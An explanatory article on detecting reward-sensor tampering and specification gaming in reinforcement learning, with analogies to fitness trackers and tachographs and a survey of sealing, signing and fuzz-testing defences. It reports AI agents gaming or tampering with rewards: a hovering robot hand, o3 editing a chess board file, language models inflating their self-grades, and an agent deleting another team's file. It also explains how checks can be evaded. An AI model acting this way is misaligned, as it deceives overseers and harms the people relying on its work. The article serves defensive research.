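# Detecting physical tampering with the sensors behind an AI system's reward

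## How a measurement becomes a reward, and what counts as tampering

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts, and a program scores the result with a number called the reward signal. A training procedure then makes the actions that came before high scores more likely. When the agent works in the physical world, the program usually has to compute the reward signal from the readings of instruments such as cameras, scales or GPS receivers. Any device whose readings enter that computation is a reward sensor. The agent can raise its score by doing the task better or by making a sensor's reading false.

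Other fields have long dealt with the same problem. Car insurers set premiums using data from devices drivers carry, transport regulators check truckers' hours using recorders in the truckers' cabs, and online game makers rank players using data from the players' own computers. All of them rely on measurements that the people being measured could falsify, so they have built checks. Whether such checks would work on an AI agent depends on what a reward is and how training uses it.

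### From a reading to a change in behaviour

Unlike board games and video games, most useful work doesn't come with a score, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Somebody therefore has to build one from things a machine can measure.

For example, a warehouse robot might pack orders into boxes on a table with a camera above it and a scale under it. After each attempt, software checks whether the camera image contains a closed box and whether the scale reads within 50 grams of the order's listed weight. The robot gets a reward of 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The company wants packed boxes, but the reward depends only on the camera image and the scale reading.

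The robot chooses its movements by a policy, a rule (in practice a neural network) that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Some randomness is deliberate, since a robot that only repeated its best-known movements would never find better ones. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, which Bista defines in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk according to how far off it is:

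$$G = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2\, r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and so on. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, the robot can learn to spend a minute folding cardboard, which earns no reward, to get the one at the end.

One of the simplest training rules, REINFORCE, makes the mechanism easy to see. After an attempt that ends in a single reward $r$, it changes the network's weights $\theta$ like this:

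$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $b$ is a running average of recent rewards. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Suppose the robot currently succeeds three times in ten, so $b = 0.3$. After a success, $r - b = 0.7$, and the rule makes the movements in that attempt more likely. After a failure, $r - b = -0.3$, and the rule makes the movements in the failed attempt less likely.

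Now suppose the robot happens to set down an open box at an angle where the ceiling lights glare off it, and the software mistakes the glare for a closed lid. The weight is right, so the reward is 1. The movements that produced the glare get the same push of 0.7 that proper packing would have got, because the formula has no term for whether the box is actually closed. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the robot having any notion of cheating. Dharna, Lu and colleagues describe a related but milder case in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Agents trained on the score of the dungeon game NetHack learned to stay in the early levels killing monsters instead of pursuing the game's goal. They write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

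### Which route the reward came by

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues sort undeserved rewards by cause. They draw everything that influences the reward as a diagram of arrows and ask which route an action's influence takes. In slightly simplified form, the model has two equations:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_t;\,\Theta^R_t)$$

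$S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, here the table, the box and the goods. $O_t$ is the sensor readings. $\Theta^O_t$ is whatever determines how the world appears in those readings, such as the camera's direction and the scale's calibration. $\Theta^R_t$ is the reward program's settings, including the 50-gram tolerance.

The company wants the robot to affect the readings through $S_t$, by changing the box. If the robot instead changes $\Theta^O_t$, so that an unpacked order looks packed, that is reward-function input tampering. Everitt and colleagues define it as changing the relationship between the task-relevant features of the world and the reading "beyond its intended range of variation". In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds that a bug in its GPS receiver lets it appear to be at the destination, so it stops driving. Reward function tampering occurs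 if the robot changes $\Theta^R_t$, say by widening the tolerance on the warehouse computer, so that the readings stay accurate but the program computes the wrong reward from them.

They illustrate both with a toy grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, some squares switch the value of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1, and the best-scoring agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. In another, the agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and can add fake diamonds to its own view, like little pictures taped to a camera lens. It scores best by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents in a similar world, and a standard agent quickly learned to tamper with the reward function. It received more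 reward than an agent designed to have no incentive to tamper but collected far fewer diamonds, so anyone comparing the two by reward alone would have picked the wrong one.

If a diagram has no route from an action through $\Theta^O_t$ to the reward, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering with the input. If there is a route, the agent may or may not gain from tampering, and the diagram alone isn't enough to tell which.

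Sensor tampering is an everyday term for input tampering. It means making a reading false, by altering the sensor, its surroundings, its connection or its data, to get a better score. Specification gaming means scoring well on accurate readings while missing the purpose of the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example, in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, and the measured height was correct. The warehouse robot would be gaming if it filled a box with the wrong goods of the right total weight, or put the tins on top of the eggs. Sealing the scale would not prevent this, because its readings would be accurate.

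### Where the line blurs

Suppose the robot rests its gripper on the scale next to a half-empty box. The scale is unaltered and correctly measures the force on its plate, but the reading is false if it is supposed to show how much is in the box.

Everitt and colleagues address this difficulty by tying the definition to task-relevant features. They want to count putting a picture in front of a camera as tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The gripper on the scale then counts too. But designers rarely write down the "intended range of variation" they have in mind. If a robot steadies a box with one finger while the scale settles, it adds a few grams, and engineers will disagree about whether that is normal handling or a false weight.

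Researchers have disagreed in the same way about a real case. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Krakovna and colleagues classify this as specification gaming and blame the human feedback. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give it as an example of reward hacking, which they distinguish from manipulation of the measurement. Dharna and colleagues list it among exploited reward functions, but call the boundary between their categories fuzzy. The general terms also overlap. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as part of the specification gaming problem, while Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering but then describe input tampering as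 a variety of gaming.

The hovering hand looks more like sensor tampering. The experimenters meant to reward a grasp, but the hand's position made the image falsely show one, so they repaired the measurement by adding visual cues that helped viewers judge depth. In a case from *CriticHack* (2026), by contrast, a model scored images of a simulated robot's work, and training amplified the stacking of the wrong object. The images were accurate, but the scoring was at fault. The researchers put every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting place, rendered the scene again and scored the new image instead. In one stacking set-up, success rose from 19% to 82%. Asking what a repair would have to change is a decent way to tell gaming from tampering. The distinction matters in practice because, as Africa and Ting argue, gaming calls for a better-specified reward, whereas tampering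 calls for an agent that cannot control its own measurement.

### Why a false reading can beat honest work

Africa and Ting also prove a small result about when tampering pays. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose some action always yields a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, suppose it is available in every situation, and suppose honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step on average. An agent that takes one honest step and then acts as well as possible gets at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that manipulates at every step gets $1/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

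$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0,$$

so the agent with the highest return always manipulates. A robot that packs nine boxes in ten still gives up a tenth of a point every time it works honestly.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, but training can come close to meeting them. Africa and Ting trained two small language models on three tasks and, in one condition, used each model's grade of its own work as its reward. On summarization, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both near 0.20. The other model, Mistral-7B, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so tampering doesn't always stop a model from doing the task. Writing down a high grade is far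 easier than fooling a camera and a scale at once. A physical check undermines the assumptions by making the false reading harder to produce or by reducing its reward below 1.

### The insured driver and the robot

A driver whose insurer sets the premium from a phone app or a small device in the car is in much the same position as the warehouse robot. The driver keeps the sensor where the insurer can't see it, and its readings affect how much the driver pays. Similarly, the company rewards the robot based on readings from a camera and scale within reach of its arm. Drivers can game the measurement as well as tamper with the sensor. For example, a driver who runs amber lights to avoid braking hard will score well even though the readings are accurate.

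The two share a less obvious weakness, which is that whoever is being measured may not need the sensor for anything else. The driver can spoil the readings of the insurer's device and still drive as well as before. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has less reason to corrupt a sensor it also relies on for its own work than one used only for the reward. A robot that steers by the overhead camera, for example, would steer worse if it blinded the camera.

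The comparison with a driver starts to fail because a robot makes far more attempts. Suppose one in 100,000 ways of moving fools both sensors. A driver who tries ten tricks in a year has about a 0.01% chance of finding one. A robot that practises a million times, perhaps largely in simulation, will find about ten.

Punishment also works differently for drivers and AI agents. A driver thinks about losing cover or facing a fraud charge, and most drivers would not tamper even if they could. An agent like the warehouse robot responds to penalties only if they reach the reward signal. If an alarm emails an engineer but the reward still goes through, training keeps strengthening the behaviour that set off the alarm. Unwritten rules don't restrain the agent either. Dharna and colleagues write that people respect limits out of common sense, while an agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented".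 This is less certain for language models, which have learned from a great deal of text about rules and consequences. But that knowledge can also encourage tampering. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades to influence its own deployment, even when the grades earn no reward.

Finally, an agent can find a false reading by accident. A driver whose phone slips under the seat and records a gentle trip will probably never connect the slip with the premium. Training makes that connection automatically, so after the first accident, the agent produces more false readings because the earlier ones were rewarded. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) added a free, exploitable reset action to a small grid puzzle. All 20 training runs solved the puzzle without the action, but only 4 of 20 did with it. Late in training, the agents used the action more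 than 45 times in a typical episode, but long failed episodes leave room for many uses, so the drop in solved runs is better evidence.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of genuine readings it flags, and its miss rate is the share of falsified readings it passes. The probability that a flagged reading is falsified also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all readings that are falsified. Suppose the warehouse collects 10,000 readings at a base rate of 1%, and its detector has a false alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%.

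| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified readings | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest readings | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The detector raises 288 alarms, and only 90 of them, or 31%, are real. If the base rate were 30%, the same detector would raise 2,840 alarms, and 95% of them would be real.

Both base rates are plausible for AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% on research engineering, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks rewrote their own reward function less than 1% of the time. These figures come from software and don't transfer to cameras and scales, but they show how much a base rate can vary with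 the task.

False alarms during training do more harm than wasting inspections, because a robot that loses its reward for honest work learns to avoid that work. *CriticHack* tried a simple rule that cancelled the reward whenever an object not mentioned in the instruction moved. The rule failed on a drawer-opening task because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers.

The two error rates also affect whether tampering earns more reward than honest work. Suppose every alarm sets the reward to 0 and every undetected tampering attempt produces a reading that earns the full reward of 1. With miss rate $m$, false alarm rate $f$ and an honest success rate of $p$, tampering earns an average reward of $m$ per attempt and honest work earns $(1-f)\,p$. For the detector in the table, these are 0.10 and $0.98\,p$. A robot that packs 30% of its boxes correctly therefore earns more by packing,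 while a beginner that manages 5% earns more by tampering. The same detector can thus be too weak to discourage tampering early in training but good enough later. The 10% miss rate is also an average over many kinds of false reading. If the detector always misses one kind, that kind earns the full reward every time, and the update rule will strengthen it over everything the detector catches.

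## Where along the chain a reading can be falsified

To avoid leaving such a gap, a detector's designers need to know every place a false reading can arise. The table lists the six places between the world and the reward and gives an example of each for the warehouse robot with its camera and scale.

| Point of attack | Example |
|---|---|
| The scene in front of the sensor | Glare makes an open box look closed |
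| The sensor itself | A knock shifts the scale's zero point, and every box seems 200 grams heavier |
| The connection | The computer receives the weight of an earlier box |
| The processing | The image software mistakes a folded flap for a lid |
| The identity of the measured party | A human colleague packs the box and the robot gets the reward |
| The time of recording | The camera takes its picture just before the lid springs open |

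Only the shifted zero point involves a faulty sensor. In the other five examples, the camera and scale work correctly, so sealing them would make no difference.

### Trackers on dogs and power tools

Some insurers offer discounts to customers who share fitness tracker data and keep up a certain level of activity, according to CBS News' *Fitness Tracker Users Turn To Creative Hacks To Increase Step Counts*. Employers also run step contests with prizes. Neither the insurer nor the employer can see who, if anyone, is wearing the tracker.

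*Fitbit Users Are Finding Creative Ways to Cheat* (Wieczner, 2016) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report on people who attached their trackers to hamster wheels, power tools, ceiling fans and pet dogs to win office contests. A dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day, above the usual human goal of 10,000, though one dog featured by CBS News logged only 2,500 in a day wearing its owner's tracker. Gadgets & Wearables describes a sales executive in Utah who was trailing two co-workers in a week-long contest, so he taped his tracker to the blade of an electric saw and left it vibrating.

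A reader of the security blog Schneier on Security (2015) described faking his step count for money. His employer paid cash into workers' health accounts for reaching a daily number of steps. His pedometer kept losing steps he had taken, and the company wanted him to pay for a new one, so he built a motorized device to shake the old one. He set the device to produce a different total each day, slightly above the target, and by his account was recorded as one of the company's more active employees. Varying the total was sensible, because another reader had warned that fifteen years of steps at exactly 60 a minute would give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

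Fitbit, which makes many of these trackers, told reporters that cheating "defeats the entire purpose" of its products. That is less true for people whose employers pay them for their steps than for people who bought a tracker to get fit.

It's hard to tell how common this kind of cheating is, and CBS News found no data on the number of cheaters. The best-known examples are demonstrations. The artists and engineers Tega Brain and Surya Mattu fixed trackers to metronomes and bicycle wheels for a project called Unfit Bits. The Glass Room's *Unfit Bits* presents the project as a comment on insurers' demand for personal data. The stories show that falsifying a step count is easy and that some people do it for very small rewards.

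Torgan's *Why it's Easy to Fool Your Activity Tracker* explains that most trackers detect movement with an accelerometer. When a tracker is attached to a metronome, the accelerometer correctly measures a regular back-and-forth motion, but the scene is false because the software counts steps on the assumption that a person is walking. When a dog wears the tracker, the steps are real, and the falsehood is in who is taking them. Better software might be able to reject a metronome's motion, but it would be much harder to detect a trick suggested by another of the blog's readers, lending the tracker to a friend who is training for a marathon.

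Some wearers found their method by accident. In posts that Wieczner collected, a motorcyclist reported that his tracker counted thousands of steps on every ride, and someone else noticed the same thing while conducting music. A tracker shows its count immediately, so wearers can see which accidents raise it. Hiding or delaying the score would make it harder for people to discover ways to tamper. This isn't an option for an AI agent in training, because training works by giving the agent its score.

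### The hand between the camera and the object

The robot hand that only seemed to hold an object also falsified the scene, though nobody had suggested the trick. Dharna and colleagues retell the experiment from the researchers' own account. The researchers wanted to train an agent without writing a reward function themselves. The simulated hand moved at random at first. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of its attempts and chose the one that looked closer to grasping the object. A program inferred a reward function from those choices, and the agent trained on it.

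The viewers saw the scene from a single camera, which loses depth. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies a distance $X$ to the side of the lens axis and a distance $Z$ in front of the lens appears in the image at

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z},$$

where $f$ is a constant of the lens. Halve both $X$ and $Z$ and the point appears in the same place. The hand therefore covers the object in the picture from anywhere on the straight line between the lens and the object, but it can only grasp the object at the far end of that line. A nearer hand does look larger, which could have warned the viewers, but evidently that clue was too weak.

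Grasping takes fine control of the fingers and hovering doesn't, so an agent that moves at random will probably come across hovering first. Once people had preferred a few clips of a hovering hand, the program's reward function rewarded hovering in later attempts, including those no person watched, so a handful of mistaken judgements could shape thousands of attempts.

The added depth cues solved the problem without any change to the hand or the training method, because the picture had lacked information about depth.

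### Cases at the sensor, the connection and the clock

Some lorry drivers have put magnets on the sensors that measure their speed. An AI agent did something comparable in the game NetHack, where its task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down a dungeon. Dharna and colleagues report that it succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than its predecessors, without ever leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, so every monster on the screen changed its appearance at random at each step. Often, one next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that tested for success used only the screen display. The agent had changed its view of the dungeon but not the dungeon itself, so this is tampering with the sensor, even if the sensor is virtual. The researchers suspect that their agent found the trick, which earlier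 agents had missed, because it explored better.

Data can also be falsified between the sensor and the scoring program, as with speed data in insured cars. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI models, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they had no hope of beating. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. That file gives the referee the positions it should judge. o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while an earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

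The AI counterpart to lending a tracker to a runner comes from StarCraft II, a war game. Researchers trained agents to command small groups of soldiers, and the rewards rose as hoped. The researchers then looked at the battles and saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. Once they did, the game's built-in program took over the soldiers and fought rather well, so the agents were rewarded for real victories that they had not won. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over.

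A driver can choose when to be measured by unplugging the insurer's device before a fast trip. An agent may get the same benefit when the measurement is merely short, as happened in an experiment with real electronics that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the best-scoring versions, to configure a circuit that should produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which normally keep such a circuit regular. One design scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The algorithm had built a radio receiver that amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals stayed stable for the 2 milliseconds over which the scoring program sampled the output, which is only 50 cycles at the target frequency. Because the circuit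 also relied on equipment outside the experiment, it is difficult to say in advance what a designer should have guarded.

### A reward model that can't tell the drawers apart

The last step before the reward is processing the sensor's reading. One of the blog's readers found that her tracker counted every stitch as a step when she knitted, although the accelerometer had measured her hand movements correctly. AI agents that work in software can sometimes rewrite the scoring program itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks with shortcuts of this sort, including chances to tamper with the functions involved in evaluating them.

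*CriticHack* studies a reward program that no agent altered. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that takes eight video frames and the instruction and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer opened at least 54 millimetres. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer opened less than that and the robot pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. The researchers took these measurements from the simulator, and Robometer had no access to them. Each training run had 5,040 attempts.

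After five runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot using the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. A different reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised both rates. The researchers then ran the policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

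| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The physical robot ran policies trained in simulation, with no further learning, so the trials show that the bad behavior persists on hardware.

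The warehouse robot's update rule helps explain the cause. The push depends on $r - b$, the reward minus the recent average. Robometer gave the starting policy's attempts an average score of 0.32, because most of them achieved little. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, so opening the right drawer got a push of about 0.32 and opening the wrong one about 0.29. Robometer scored the right drawer slightly higher, but any outcome that scores above the average becomes more common.

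*CriticHack* makes this exact for a training method that penalizes the policy for straying from its starting point $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy makes each possible attempt $\tau$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Let $p(c)$ be the frequency of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer. While training is still gentle, meaning that $1/\beta$ is close to zero,

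$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r],$$

with both averages taken over the starting policy's attempts. If the right-hand side is positive, the outcome becomes more frequent. Under stronger training, the outcomes with the very highest scores crowd out the rest, and if those are wrong-object failures, success can fall.

Robometer passed the two checks that engineers commonly make on a reward model. Task success rose in training, and a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, which is the usual measure of how well a model separates the two. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely above chance. More than three quarters of the failures were feeble attempts that any reward model would score low, so the 85% figure hid the model's weakness on wrong-drawer failures.

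The proposed test needs no training. Engineers run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all of them with the reward model. The test predicts that training will make wrong-object failures more common if they score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. On the drawer task, they could replace any attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. It chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red one. The test flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The test was right in all nine studies the researchers tried, seven of them predicted before training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label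 from video when no simulator is available.

The repair was to score re-rendered images in which the other objects were back in their starting places. This lowered the average score of a wrong-drawer attempt from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, and the wrong-object failures stopped growing. The improvement carried over to the physical robot. Rendering the final scene again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. The repair needs a simulator that can do this, so an engineer who trains a robot directly in a real kitchen cannot use it.

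This was an error in the reward model rather than sensor tampering, since the video clearly showed which drawer the robot had opened. Sealing the camera or adding a second one would not have prevented the error in the drawer task, because the reward model would still have misjudged accurate video. As with the hovering hand, though, training rewarded a failure because it looked like progress, and the failure could not be detected from the rising reward.

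### How much of the evidence is physical

Plenty of evidence shows people tampering with physical sensors, but very little shows AI agents doing so. The grasping hand and its camera existed only in simulation. The training in *CriticHack* was also simulated, and its 480 physical trials concern a reward model's mistake rather than sensor tampering. The clearest physical case, the radio circuit, is more than two decades old and involved a simple search algorithm.

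Evidence from software is far more abundant. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on tasks that an automated check could pass or fail. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Office workers spread tampering similarly when they swap tips about step counters. Outside the laboratory, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, including 87 of metric spoofing and 45 of test tampering. The reports are unverified and a language model sorted them into categories, so the counts are only a rough guide.

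The best comparison between models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates for individual models are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, but a margin of that size could not explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

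Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than sensor tampering. It includes interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion did free the space, so any measurement of the free space would have been accurate. The cheating rates therefore don't measure how often a robot would blind its own camera.

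These figures give an idea of how much the base rate can depend on the choice of model. Suppose rates for physical sensors varied as widely, and the warehouse's detector still had a false alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%. About 27% of the alarms would be real with a robot that falsified 0.8% of its readings, compared with about 99% with a robot that falsified 62.8%.

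## Sealing the sensor, signing its data and testing that it still works

A lorry driver who has used up the day's permitted driving hours may want the lorry to look parked. In the European Union, a tachograph records those hours. Its motion sensor, typically at the gearbox, detects the rotation of a part that turns in step with the wheels. The sensor sends the signal to a vehicle unit in the cab, which calculates speed and distance and stores them under the driver's name.

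Makers need a security certificate before they can sell a tachograph motion sensor. *Digital Tachograph* (2017), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out what the sensor must withstand, assuming a highly capable attacker. These requirements are still in force, and *Digital Tachograph Motion Sensor PP Clarifications* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains how to apply them.

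### A case that records its own opening

If the sensor's case can open, the sensor must detect any opening, even after six months without external power. Cutting the power first doesn't prevent detection, although the sensor may wait until power returns to store the event. If the case can't open, an attempt to break in must leave marks that an inspector can easily see. A magnet can affect the sensor through a closed case, so the sensing element must be immune to magnetic fields, or the sensor must detect them so that the vehicle unit can record a fault.

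Signs of tampering on a case deter a driver because an inspector may find them. They would do little to stop a robot in training, which would keep earning rewards for false weight readings until the inspection. A switch that detects when the case is opened and immediately stops the reward would work much better, provided the robot can't reach the switch.

### Tying a reading to a device and a moment

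A driver could also leave the sensor alone and alter its signal on the way to the cab. A cryptographic signature lets the receiver detect this. For the warehouse scale, the computer would begin by sending a random number $n$ that it has never used before. The scale weighs the box and puts the weight $w$, its own serial number $d$ and the number $n$ into one message. Using a secret key $k$ stored inside its case, it computes a short code from the message:

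$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(d,\, n,\, w)$$

The computer then checks the code against the message. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code for a different weight. If someone resends the signed weight of an earlier box, the computer rejects the message because it contains an old random number.

A tachograph's motion sensor and vehicle unit share secret keys, whereas anyone can check a true signature with a public key. Shared keys protect against altered readings about as well. A workshop pairs the two devices, and the pairing works only when a workshop card is present. The motion sensor has no clock, so the vehicle unit adds the date and time to the sensor's event records.

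After a set number of failed pairing attempts, at most 20, the sensor records the failure but goes on sending speed pulses without protection. Presumably an unprotected speed signal is better for a lorry than none. A reward program should not give rewards for readings that nobody can verify, because an agent that broke the pairing would otherwise still earn them.

In *Breaking Fitness Records without Moving*, Fereidooni, Classen and colleagues (2017) rated Fitbit's security above that of its competitors, but they still got false activity credited to an account. Newer trackers encrypted their activity records all the way to the company's server, but the server also accepted unencrypted records. Those had only a checksum, which catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes, because anyone can calculate it from the data. With access to a tracker's hardware, the researchers also produced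 false records with valid encryption. Signing a reading is therefore of little use if the measured party can access the electronics that sign it.

A signal can be false before it reaches the sensor. A satellite navigation receiver, for example, works out its position from radio signals, which a nearby transmitter can imitate. Since 24 July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered what the European Commission (2025) calls a "digital signature" on their navigation data as an operational service. Each satellite broadcasts a code made with a secret key and discloses the key a little later. The receiver then checks that the key is genuine and that it fits the earlier code. A forger learns the key too late to use it. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, notes in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* that receivers don't have to store any secrets. According to Eurowag's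 *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026), newly registered vehicles have needed a tachograph that uses the service since 24 December 2025.

Galileo's OSNMA service authenticates the navigation message, which includes the satellites' orbits and clock data (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025, *Galileo OSNMA*). But a position also depends on when each signal arrives. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, so a delay of one microsecond makes a satellite seem 300 metres farther away, even though the message is still genuine. According to EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a further service should protect the distance measurement too. Fernandez Hernandez's timeline puts its launch after 2027. For now, the signature makes false positions harder to produce but doesn't rule them out.

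A device can also sign evidence about its own software, which is called attestation. It computes a fingerprint of its program and signs it together with the receiver's random number. The receiver then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the calculations themselves. A power or water company proves cryptographically that it ran an agreed attack detector on its sensor data, and a regulator can check the proof without seeing the data. The company then can't suppress an alarm unnoticed. But the proof covers only the calculation, so it doesn't guarantee that the readings are true.

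Certified equipment can still have security flaws. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists vulnerable tachograph software from Continental and Stoneridge, which supply practically the whole European market. Compulsory updates start in July and September 2026, but lorries already on the road can wait until their next periodic inspection. IRU (2026), an association of road transport operators, complains that Continental charges its customers for the repair while Stoneridge pays for it.

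### Testing a sensor with secret settings

In a nuclear arms inspection, the country under inspection has a strong motive to tamper and the resources of a state. It may also have time alone with the inspectors' equipment, to check that the equipment is safe around warheads and doesn't leak secrets. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that the country can defeat most seals without anyone noticing.

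In their test, before handing over a radiation detector, the inspector chooses random settings, measures a known radioactive source at each one and keeps the settings secret. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the measurements. An unaltered detector should give the same results, apart from random variation. Altered software may work correctly at the usual settings, but whoever wrote it doesn't know which unusual ones the inspector will try.

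Each measurement is a spectrum, which counts the gamma rays in each of 1,024 energy channels. Radioactive decay is random, so even two honest spectra differ. If channel $j$ counts $p_j$ rays the first time and $p'_j$ the second, the comparison is

$$\frac{\chi^2}{\nu} = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{j=1}^{1024}\frac{(p_j-p'_j)^2}{p_j+p'_j}.$$

The denominator estimates how large the squared difference should be by chance, so pairs of counts taken without tampering score about 1. A channel that counts 400 rays and then 430 contributes 900/830, or about 1.1, while one that counts 400 and then 500 contributes about 11.

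The researchers tried the test on two kinds of tampering, with 100 pairs of spectra for each. In one, altered software added 10% to the counts whenever the detector's clock showed a particular hour. The alteration was in a shared software library, so a fingerprint of the measurement program alone would have missed it. But the inspector's random settings included the clock time, and 38 of the 100 comparisons crossed the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none for the unaltered detector.

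In the other case, the software pushed the total count towards an expected value, and 70 of 100 comparisons crossed a threshold of 4. The researchers had raised the threshold to allow for drift in the detector, but one comparison with the unaltered detector still crossed it, possibly because the detector had just started up. Under their rule, a single crossing raises the alarm, so an honest country would have faced an accusation.

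The number of tests needed depends on how often the tampering is active. If it affects a share $q$ of the possible settings and every affected test reveals it, then $N$ random tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^N.$$

With 100 tests, tampering that is active one day in seven escapes detection about twice in ten million times. Tampering that affects one setting in a thousand escapes 90% of the time. Tampering always escapes if the tests never meet the condition that activates it. Vavrek and colleagues tested with radioactive caesium, and they acknowledge that software that tampers only when weapons-grade uranium or plutonium is present would pass. They compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests.

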